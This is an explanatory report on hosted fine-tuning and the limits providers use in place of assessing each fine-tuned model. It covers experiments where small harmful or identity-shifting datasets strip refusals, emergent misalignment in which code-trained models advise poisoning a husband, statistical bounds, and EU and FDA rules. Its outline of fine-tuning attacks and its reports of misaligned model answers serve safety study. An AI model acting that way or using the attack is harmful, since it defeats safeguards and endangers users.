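# Limits that providers place on hosted fine-tuning jobs in place of assessing each fine-tuned model

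## What happens in a hosted fine-tuning job, and why can it undo safety training?

In hosted fine-tuning, a company that runs a large language model trains a new version of it on a customer's data. The training runs on the company's machines, through an interface the company controls, and the customer never receives the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Customers use the service to get a steadier style, a fixed output format or better results in a specialised field than they can get with written instructions alone.

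A job starts from a base model, which here means a finished model that the provider has trained to refuse harmful requests and has put through a safety evaluation. (Some authors use the term for a raw model before any instruction training.) The job produces a fine-tuned model, a new set of weights that nobody has evaluated. To be as confident in it as in the base model, the provider would need a per-model assessment, meaning a full safety evaluation comparable to the one the base model received. Because one base model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, providers and researchers have turned to less demanding measures: limits on the training, corrections to the resulting weights, and short automated tests before the customer may use the model.

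### One job, step by step

Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers claims questions in its house style. Its staff write a file of example conversations, one per line, each with a user's message, the answer the model ought to give and usually a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asks for at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The content is entirely the customer's affair at this point. The provider decides the format and which base models are open to fine-tuning. (OpenAI has begun to wind its service down. It no longer admits new users, though existing ones can still create jobs for a time.)

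After the customer uploads the training file, the provider may screen it. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company's Azure cloud service checks the file for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content before training starts, and the job fails if any of that content exceeds a set severity level. The customer cannot change this level, but learns which categories caused the failure and can edit the file and try again.

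The customer picks the base model and can adjust a few settings that affect how strongly training changes it, typically the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. The provider controls the rest, including the training code, the range of values allowed for each setting, and whether the job updates every weight or trains a small add-on.

When training ends, the new model may have to pass an automated test, called a deployment gate, before the customer can use it. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a gate that covers 13 categories of harmful content. OpenAI blocks a model if too many of the evaluated examples in any one category fail. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

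A model that passes gets an identifier, which the customer's software uses in its requests in place of the base model's name. The customer can also choose a checkpoint, a copy saved at the end of an earlier epoch. The customer then writes the system prompts and decides who can talk to the model. The provider still holds the weights and runs every request, so it can block access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* includes a warning that a whole organisation can lose its access after repeated policy violations.

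### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning means training on examples of the desired answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the base model's weights, sᵢ for the system prompt of example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the customer's answer. In words: make each of the customer's answers as probable as possible, given what came before it.

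Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, computes which direction to shift each trainable weight to make the answers more probable, and shifts it that way. The learning rate scales the shift. An epoch is one full pass through the training file, so a file of ten examples, processed as one batch for five epochs, takes five steps.

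Updating every weight leaves the provider with a full-sized copy of the model for each customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The inner dimension r is the rank. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model at the first step, and training then updates both matrices. BA can change W's output along at most r independent directions, however long the job runs.

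*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4096 by 4096 matrix adapted at rank 8. The full matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while the two thin matrices trained in its place hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. Training so few numbers does not by itself mean a small change in behaviour.

### Why refusals weaken when the data never mentions them

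The objective above covers only the customer's answers. It has no term for refusing to help build a bomb, so it doesn't penalize a change that makes that refusal less likely. Training on the insurer's claims answers can cause such a change because the same weights produce both the answers and the refusals. An ordinary customer file also consists almost entirely of requests that get an answer, so training on it can strengthen a general tendency to comply.

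Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which earlier behaviour fades once training no longer includes it. The other is an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless. Their policy brief on the same experiments, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), adds that fine-tuning seems to remove guardrails and expose behaviour already present in the model, since the fine-tuned models also complied with kinds of request that the training examples had not covered.

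Researchers have not settled how fine-tuning undoes safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists rival explanations from earlier work: a few outlier examples whose gradients conflict with safety, overly aggressive training settings, and the curvature of the loss landscape (roughly, how sharply performance changes as the weights move). It proposes instead that benign training disrupts a routing mechanism near the model's output that turns harmful requests into refusals. The disagreement matters to providers because each explanation points to a different remedy, such as filtering outliers out of the training file or capping the training settings.

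### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. To measure safety, they wrote a test of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmful-response rate includes only responses graded 5, so it leaves out partial compliance.

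The experiments used three kinds of training data. The harmful data paired 10 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The identity-shifting data was ten handwritten conversations in which the model takes on the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and affirms its obedience before doing a harmless task, such as writing a joke about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of these conversations. The benign data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and for Llama also from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection about images.

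| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

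The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama it took five training steps.

The rows measure different situations. In the two attacks, the researchers used system prompts that call for obedience, and in the identity-shifting test they also opened each request with a phrase addressed to the obedient agent. The same system prompts had little effect on the models before fine-tuning, so the training did cause the change, but the attack figures show what a determined customer can extract rather than what a casual user would encounter. The benign rows use each dataset's standard system prompt, which is closer to an ordinary deployment. Their figures are smaller, but they may be more troubling for a provider with mostly honest customers.

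Both models are now old, but later work has found that benign fine-tuning often weakens safety in newer ones too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially lowered the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though by less than harmful data did. On the safety score in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark where higher is safer, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a medical fine-tune of it scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three medical model families were less safe than the models they started from, but one, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. A provider therefore cannot tell from the subject of the data whether benign fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals.

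### Emergent misalignment

Besides removing refusals, which becomes visible when somebody asks for something harmful, fine-tuning can make a model give malicious answers to innocuous questions. Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported this in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no sign of it. One fine-tuned model later recommended muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. The fine-tuned models gave plainly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of innocuous questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without this training almost never did.

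This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on data from one narrow domain. A model can develop it and still refuse harmful requests, as the researchers' model did when they asked for a napalm recipe. On innocuous questions, their code-trained models gave malicious answers far more often than models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Model size also seemed to matter, since GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code.

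Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced and extended the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it misaligned on 44 unrelated test prompts. Training on the correct answers did not, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control across eight open-weight models and found almost no misalignment after training on good answers to the same prompts. The effect therefore comes from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning on the topic alone.

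The size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, several times the 5.9% found with the original, larger question set. Domingues and colleagues warn against such comparisons because the rate changes with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Rao, Gong and colleagues are more sceptical. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), they reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset.

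The cause of emergent misalignment is also disputed. Wang and colleagues argue that bad data amplifies "persona" features, which are internal directions that correspond to villainous or toxic characters in the pre-training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open-weight models. Artificially strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the data implies, or to properties of the training process.

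It is unclear how often a real customer's fine-tuning job would cause broad misalignment. The standard datasets are synthetic, and in most of them every answer is bad. When Wang and colleagues used natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned. That is somewhat reassuring, but diluting the bad data can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions, but it was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string.

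### Accident, side effect and intent

These experiments describe three different situations, and a measure that works in one may be useless in another.

In cases of accidental damage, the insurer uploads ordinary claims conversations and gets back a model that refuses less than it used to. The insurer did not want this and would accept a correction. Broad side effects come from narrow data with something wrong in it, such as an unaudited code archive, and the model then misbehaves on subjects unrelated to that data. This customer may be as honest as the insurer, but testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests can miss the harm. A malicious customer picks data to remove the refusals and can submit a different file after each rejection.

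The provider cannot always tell from the file alone which customer it is dealing with. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for an entirely benign dataset that does the most damage to safety training. Such a file might look no different from the insurer's.

### Why not assess every model?

The most direct solution would be to evaluate each fine-tuned model as thoroughly as the base model, but this is difficult partly because there are so many of them. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 LoRA versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes of storage, against 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. LoRA made it easier to produce another version but no easier to evaluate it. Open-weight models give a sense of the scale, since anyone can count their derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on the model-sharing site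 Hugging Face.

Evaluating each model well also takes a lot of work. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark covers only eight kinds of misbehaviour, but it has 3,202 test items and uses two judges to score ten responses to each free-form prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by the National Research Council Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation, across the settings open to the user, before anyone trusts an estimate of a fine-tuned model's safety. To meet that standard, the provider would have to repeat the customer's training job several times for each assessment.

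Assessing each model would also cause delays. OpenAI tells customers to expect a job to take minutes or hours, and a sample job in its guide, which ran ten epochs over a tiny file, finished about 15 minutes after it was created. An assessment of even a few days would take much longer than the training. Customers are then supposed to inspect the result, adjust the data and train again, and each round produces another untested model.

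Customers' data is often confidential. Qi and colleagues note that inspecting it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and Microsoft runs its automated tests in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. But an assessor who has never seen the training data would not know which prompts to try. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the misbehaviour appeared only when the prompts resembled that data.

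## What would have to be true for limits on training to replace an assessment of each model?

A provider that cannot assess every fine-tuned model might try to show in advance that no job its service accepts can do much damage. Its assessment of the base model would then also hold for customers' fine-tuned versions. The assessed bounds are the range of training jobs, or of resulting behaviour, for which the provider makes this claim. A provider might set them at 10,000 training examples, three epochs and rank 8.

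### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The provider assessed the base model and found its level of harm acceptable.
2. Every job that the service permits stays within stated limits.
3. Any job within those limits produces a model whose harm stays below a stated level.
4. The provider enforces the limits.
5. The conditions of use have not changed since the assessment.

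If all five are true, every fine-tuned model stays below the stated level, and the provider knows this without testing any of them.

Most of these premises concern things that the provider owns or can observe. It has the results of the base model's assessment, and its training software can read and cap epochs, rank and learning rate. The provider can still make mistakes. For example, if customers can start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned, five jobs of three epochs add up to fifteen, so the cap has to apply to the total across successive jobs.

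The conditions of use are harder to hold fixed, since customers often fine-tune a model to do something new with it. The insurer might connect its model to software that approves payments. Even if training barely changed the model, an assessment of the base model as a chatbot would be a poor predictor of how often the new system pays fraudulent claims.

The argument depends most on the third premise, that the limits contain the harm. The provider can verify the other premises by inspecting one base model and one service, but this one is a prediction about every training file a customer could write, and there are far too many to test. A small job can also have a large effect. The smallest attack by Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples. Any cap on the size or length of a job that accommodates ordinary customers would also allow that attack, so something else would have to stop it.

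The provider also has to say what it means by harm and what level it will tolerate. Suppose it promises a harmful-response rate below 2% on a fixed list of harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment could still meet that standard, so the provider needs a separate argument for each kind of harm it wants to cover.

### Three strengths of claim

"Our limits contain the harm" could mean at least three things. The most demanding is a proof that covers every permitted job. Let J be the set of permitted jobs, M(j) the model that job j produces, H(M(j)) that model's measured harm and τ the level the provider has promised not to exceed. The claim is then:

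H(M(j)) ≤ τ for every j in J

A proof of this kind would cover all customers, including malicious ones, because it makes no assumption about how they choose their data.

One conceivable route to a proof is to bound how far the fine-tuned model's answers can depart from the base model's. For a given prompt, the total variation distance between the two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. If that distance is at most 0.01, the fine-tuned model's chance of giving a harmful response can exceed the base model's by at most one percentage point. The difficulty is how tight the bound has to be. Researchers more often measure drift as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts the total variation distance at no more than √(KL/2). To guarantee a distance of 0.01 this way, the KL divergence over a whole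 response would have to stay below 0.0002, or about one millionth per token in a 200-token response. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

An insurer would not pay for a fine-tuned model whose answers to its claims questions barely differed from the original's. The provider would therefore have to exempt the customer's task from the bound and guarantee the bound on every other prompt. It would also need a theorem linking the limits it can set, such as rank or epochs, to the probabilities of the model's responses. Measuring small drift on a sample of prompts would not prove the bound, because the drift could be larger on other prompts.

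A less demanding claim covers only the jobs that customers ordinarily submit. It tolerates some unsafe models but caps their share at ε:

P(H(M(j)) > τ) ≤ ε for a job j drawn at random from ordinary jobs

The provider can support this claim by sampling jobs and fully assessing the resulting models. The claim covers accidental damage, because the insurer's job is an ordinary one. It also covers honest customers whose flawed data has broad side effects, as long as the assessment tests for bad behaviour beyond the customer's subject.

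The weakest claim is that a measure usually reduces harm. The evidence for it comes from fine-tuning several models with and without the measure and finding less harm with it. That can be a good reason to adopt the measure, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on harm. If a measure prevented three quarters of the harmful responses Llama gave after training on Alpaca, the remaining rate would still be about 4%, more than ten times the base model's. An average over five datasets also provides little information about the worst result across the next thousand datasets.

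### What 300 safe jobs would establish

Suppose a provider picks 300 customer jobs at random, assesses each resulting model in full and finds every one acceptable. To see how many unsafe models could remain among the rest, let p be the true share of jobs that produce an unsafe model. The chance that all 300 sampled jobs come out safe is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p were 1%, this chance would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance equals 5%:

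p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

A bound of 1% may sound reassuring, but a provider with 10,000 fine-tuned models could still have about 100 unsafe ones. The bound is not an estimate, and the real number could be zero. The sample just can't distinguish between zero and 100 at this level of confidence. Larger samples help in proportion to their size:

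| Sampled jobs, none unsafe | 95% upper bound on the unsafe share | Unsafe models this allows among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

A single unsafe model in the sample of 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A provider that wanted 95% confidence that none of its 10,000 models was unsafe would have to assess 9,500 of them, because a random sample of that size would still miss a single unsafe model one time in twenty. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work only if the provider can tolerate a small share of unsafe models.

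Whether 100 unsafe models would be tolerable depends on the harm they could do, so a provider could reasonably accept the 1% bound for one harm and reject it for another. A hundred models that sometimes write an insulting joke are a nuisance. But if the base model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, even one fine-tuned version that no longer refuses requests could be too many.

The calculation also depends on conditions that a real service might not meet. It treats the jobs as independent, but one customer may submit 50 near-identical files, and 50 safe results from them are closer to one observation than to 50. The 1% bound applies to all jobs taken together, so if only 30 of the sampled jobs were medical, the bound for medical jobs alone would be 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the assessment never passes an unsafe model, and any such errors would weaken the bound.

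The bound also goes out of date if the provider replaces the base model, raises the cap on epochs or attracts a new kind of customer, because the old sample no longer represents new jobs. The provider could keep the estimate current by assessing a random share of new jobs every month, but this would require many full assessments, and the provider would still learn little about malicious customers.

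### Customers who choose their data to defeat the limits

The sampling argument works only if future jobs resemble the sampled ones, and a malicious customer deliberately submits one that doesn't. The 1% is how often ordinary files happen to produce an unsafe model. An attacker searches for a file that will, so it doesn't matter how rare such files are among other customers' jobs.

No insurer or software company would by chance write a file like the ten identity-shifting conversations of Qi and colleagues, so a random sample of 300 ordinary jobs, or even 3,000, would almost certainly contain nothing like it. Even if every model in the sample were safe and the sample accurately represented the customers it covered, the first customer to upload those ten conversations could still get a model that complied with most harmful requests.

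Attackers can also try more than once. If the true rate of unsafe models is 1%, a customer who submitted 100 ordinary files chosen at random would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe model. Attackers would do better, because they can learn from each rejection and each attempt costs little. If someone publishes a file that works, others can copy it, and a kind of job that was absent from the sample becomes common.

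Evidence that the limits stop attackers has to come from people who are trying to break them. A provider could hire specialists, tell them exactly what the limits are and let them design training files for a month. If they fail, attackers with similar skill, information and time would probably fail too. This is useful to know, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage of future jobs for which the limits would hold, and a cleverer attack could break them the next day. Only a proof that the limits hold for every permitted job would remove the dependence on how hard people had tried to break them.

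### A precedent in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets some manufacturers change an approved AI product without seeking permission each time. Software that reads medical scans may improve with retraining, but a significant change to a medical device ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA. To avoid repeated submissions, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts.

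The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), these changes have to be specific, limited and verifiable. A company whose software flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans might propose to retrain it on images from two additional scanner models. A proposal to "improve the software with new data" would be too vague.

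The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce each change. According to the National Law Review, it covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. In the CT example, the manufacturer would say where the new scans come from, how it keeps test scans out of the training data, and what share of bleeds the retrained software must detect before hospitals receive it.

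In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. For instance, retraining on data from the new scanners might make the software worse on the old ones, and the company would have to explain how its tests would detect that.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk note that a change still needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria.

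The plan resembles the argument for training limits because a regulator examines a range of future changes once, and the manufacturer may then make changes within that range. But the manufacturer still tests every new version, and avoids only another regulatory review. The precedent therefore supports combining limits with a test agreed in advance, but offers little support for dropping the test.

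A general-purpose fine-tuning service also lacks several features that make the FDA's arrangement workable. The CT software has one intended use, while customers of a fine-tuning service can pursue thousands of uses that the provider never hears about. The manufacturer chooses the new training data and can describe it beforehand, but in hosted fine-tuning the customer chooses the data after the base model has been assessed. Doctors can establish whether a scan shows a bleed, so the company can state a required detection rate. For open-ended conversation, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and nobody can list all the prompts that matter. A manufacturer also has no reason to sabotage its own product, whereas some fine-tuning customers want to remove the model's safeguards.

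A provider could recover some of these features by offering a narrower service. For example, if customers could only train a model to sort insurance claims into fixed categories, and the software rejected any other output, the provider could describe the changes in advance and measure errors against correct answers. This service would be much less useful than general fine-tuning.

### The EU guidelines and the one-third threshold

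In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the Commission's view on whether fine-tuning makes the insurer a provider too, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force.

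The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A customer may be unable to find out or estimate that original amount, in which case the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

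Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. The European Commission notes that training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so for a given model, amounts of text can be roughly compared. Suppose developers trained the base model on 10 trillion tokens, and the insurer fine-tunes it for three epochs on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. The insurer would need more than 200,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

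The threshold determines who has legal duties and should not be read as a safety limit. Attacks that remove a model's refusals with ten examples fall far below it, and the Commission doesn't claim that models below it are safe. The Commission's explanation also bears on the third premise. It reasons that, above the threshold, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" that a modification causes. The Commission doesn't say that the provider can foresee the change below the threshold, though its reasoning might suggest so. The experiments give little reason to assume that the provider can.

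If the insurer does not become a provider, the duties probably stay with the company that made the base model. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines this way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), even when the original provider did not make the modification. The firm notes an exception when the customer places the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark.

Hosted fine-tuning makes the original provider even more likely to be responsible. In a footnote, the European Commission leaves it to be decided case by case whether the original provider or the customer is modifying the model. It says that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API, the kind of interface that hosted services use. The Commission could therefore treat the original provider as the modifier. Under the guidelines, later development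 by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout that lifecycle.

### What the Code of Practice requires of the original provider

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and singles out four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An insurer's chatbot that became rude or gave poor medical advice would mostly fall outside the chapter.

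The chapter doesn't require signatories to fully assess every fine-tuned model. Its definition of a model allows for many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes". When assessing risk, a signatory must consider all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. One assessment could cover thousands of small customer models if the signatory has good grounds for treating them together.

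Those grounds would go into the Model Report, a document that signatories give to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models. In it, the signatory must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, include a safety margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A provider could include its assessed bounds in this report, stating, for example, that its conclusion holds only for jobs up to a certain size and only if customers don't find a way around the data checks.

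Under the Code, signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give material changes through further post-training as an example. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must complete a full risk assessment before releasing that change. The Code leaves unclear how this applies to a customer's job, but the answer depends on whether the limits contain the harm. If the existing justification already covers all permitted jobs, a new job within the limits gives no reason for an update. Otherwise, a job that materially changed the risk could require a full assessment before the customer used the model.

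The Code comes closest to a shortcut with its category of "similarly safe or safer" models, which relieves a signatory of some duties, such as independent external evaluation. To use the category, the signatory must compare the new model with a reference model that has passed a full assessment, and an assessed base model could serve as the reference. The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the systemic risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

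These conditions fall well short of accepting limits on training in place of an assessment, because the signatory must still run benchmarks on each new model, though this is much cheaper than a full assessment. The benchmarks may also miss a loss of refusals, because fine-tuning can remove them without making the model more capable. The condition about safety mitigations covers this possibility, but given the published experiments, a provider would struggle to call weaker refusals unforeseeable.

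The Code also requires signatories to plan for malicious customers. Safety mitigations must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, and Samwald and colleagues name fine-tuning attacks as an example. The more a signatory relies on a mitigation to conclude that a risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. Evaluators must be at least as able as relevant attackers to draw dangerous capabilities out of the model. A provider that relied on training limits would therefore have to let skilled people attack them, since testing a sample of ordinary jobs would not be enough.

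The same rules suggest another way to deal with severe misuse. A provider can test a version of the base model with its refusals removed. If that version can't give meaningful help with a biological weapon, a customer who removes the refusals gains little, and the provider doesn't need training limits to keep them in place. This works only while the model is too weak to be dangerous and fine-tuning doesn't teach it the missing skills. It also doesn't address emergent misalignment.

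In the Code, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, including the time to design the tests. At 20 days per model, a single team that fully evaluated the sample of 300 models one after another would need 6,000 business days, or about 24 years. The total would be lower if the team reused test designs, much of which would carry over from one fine-tuned model to the next.

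Neither the guidelines nor the Code treats limits on training as a substitute for assessment. Under the Code, a provider could still argue that one assessment covers many fine-tuned versions, and signatories need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. But the provider would have to supply the evidence, and the Code's examples of safety mitigations do not include caps on rank or epochs.

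The one-third threshold was still in the Commission's FAQ in April 2026, but the Commission may change the figures behind it. Its priorities for 2026 include a review of compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The summary does not specify which thresholds. A change to the 10²⁵ figure would also move the fallback threshold for customers who do not know how much computation went into the original model.

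Enforcement has changed more than the rules have. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for failing to meet their duties, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies until the power to fine took effect, and expected those discussions to intensify.

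## What do hosted services limit and test today?

OpenAI and Microsoft test each customer's fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Their tests are automated and take far less time than the 20 business days that the EU's Code considers appropriate. Amazon and Google publish less about testing and leave more of it to the customer. Most services also restrict the training settings, although the reasons they give have little to do with safety.

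### A short test of every model

OpenAI says that its safety checks cover all fine-tuned models. A model must pass checks in 13 categories before deployment: two each on hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data, and one each on threatening harassment, violence, propaganda, instructions for illegal acts, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, so a model that passes on hate can still fail on instructions for illegal acts.

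Some of the categories are broad. "Violence" covers any depiction of physical injury, and a model that handled accident claims for an insurer would describe injuries routinely. Whether those descriptions would count against it depends on the test prompts and the threshold. OpenAI's guide gives neither, so outsiders can't infer a harmful-response rate from a pass.

If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories were responsible and suggests using that information to improve the training data. The insurer could add suitable refusals to its data and train again. An attacker learns from the same message which kind of harmful answer made the model fail.

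Customers can also use the checkpoints from the last three epochs of a job, which are complete models. OpenAI describes testing "the resulting model" but doesn't say whether it also tests earlier checkpoints.

Microsoft's Azure hosts some of OpenAI's models under its own rules. In November 2025 these rules covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and Microsoft still labelled the system a preview. If the training file passes the check described earlier, Azure trains the model, simulates a conversation with it and measures how often its replies contain violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. Customers can't deploy a model that exceeds the acceptable rate. Microsoft says it tests base models the same way. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters, and they don't pay for a training run whose model fails.

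Unlike OpenAI's categories, Azure's four include no separate category for illegal instructions, propaganda or sensitive data. The two services could therefore run quite different tests on versions of GPT-4o mini trained on the same file.

Microsoft keeps only the verdict on each model, which protects the customer's data. The verdicts are enough to count how many models fail, but Microsoft can't check later how narrowly the others passed or whether a new base model has shifted the scores.

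Both companies therefore run a reduced assessment of each fine-tuned model. Because they can measure some of the effects after training, they don't have to predict how every permitted file will affect a model, which is the hardest premise of the argument for training limits. They depend instead on a small, narrow test in place of a large one. OpenAI's categories all concern harmful content. None measures new capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software, and none is specifically for bad advice in answer to an innocent question.

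### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

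Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI will remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues demonstrated their ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

OpenAI gives no reason for closing its fine-tuning platform. Its list of retirements begins with a general remark that it regularly retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. That remark is about models, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI is closing the platform for safety reasons.

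The closure also affects customers' own testing. OpenAI advises customers to evaluate their fine-tuned models themselves, and its guide directs them to OpenAI's Evals platform. That platform becomes read-only on 31 October 2026 and shuts down on 30 November. OpenAI suggests moving to Promptfoo, another testing tool.

### Safety claims about unpublished methods

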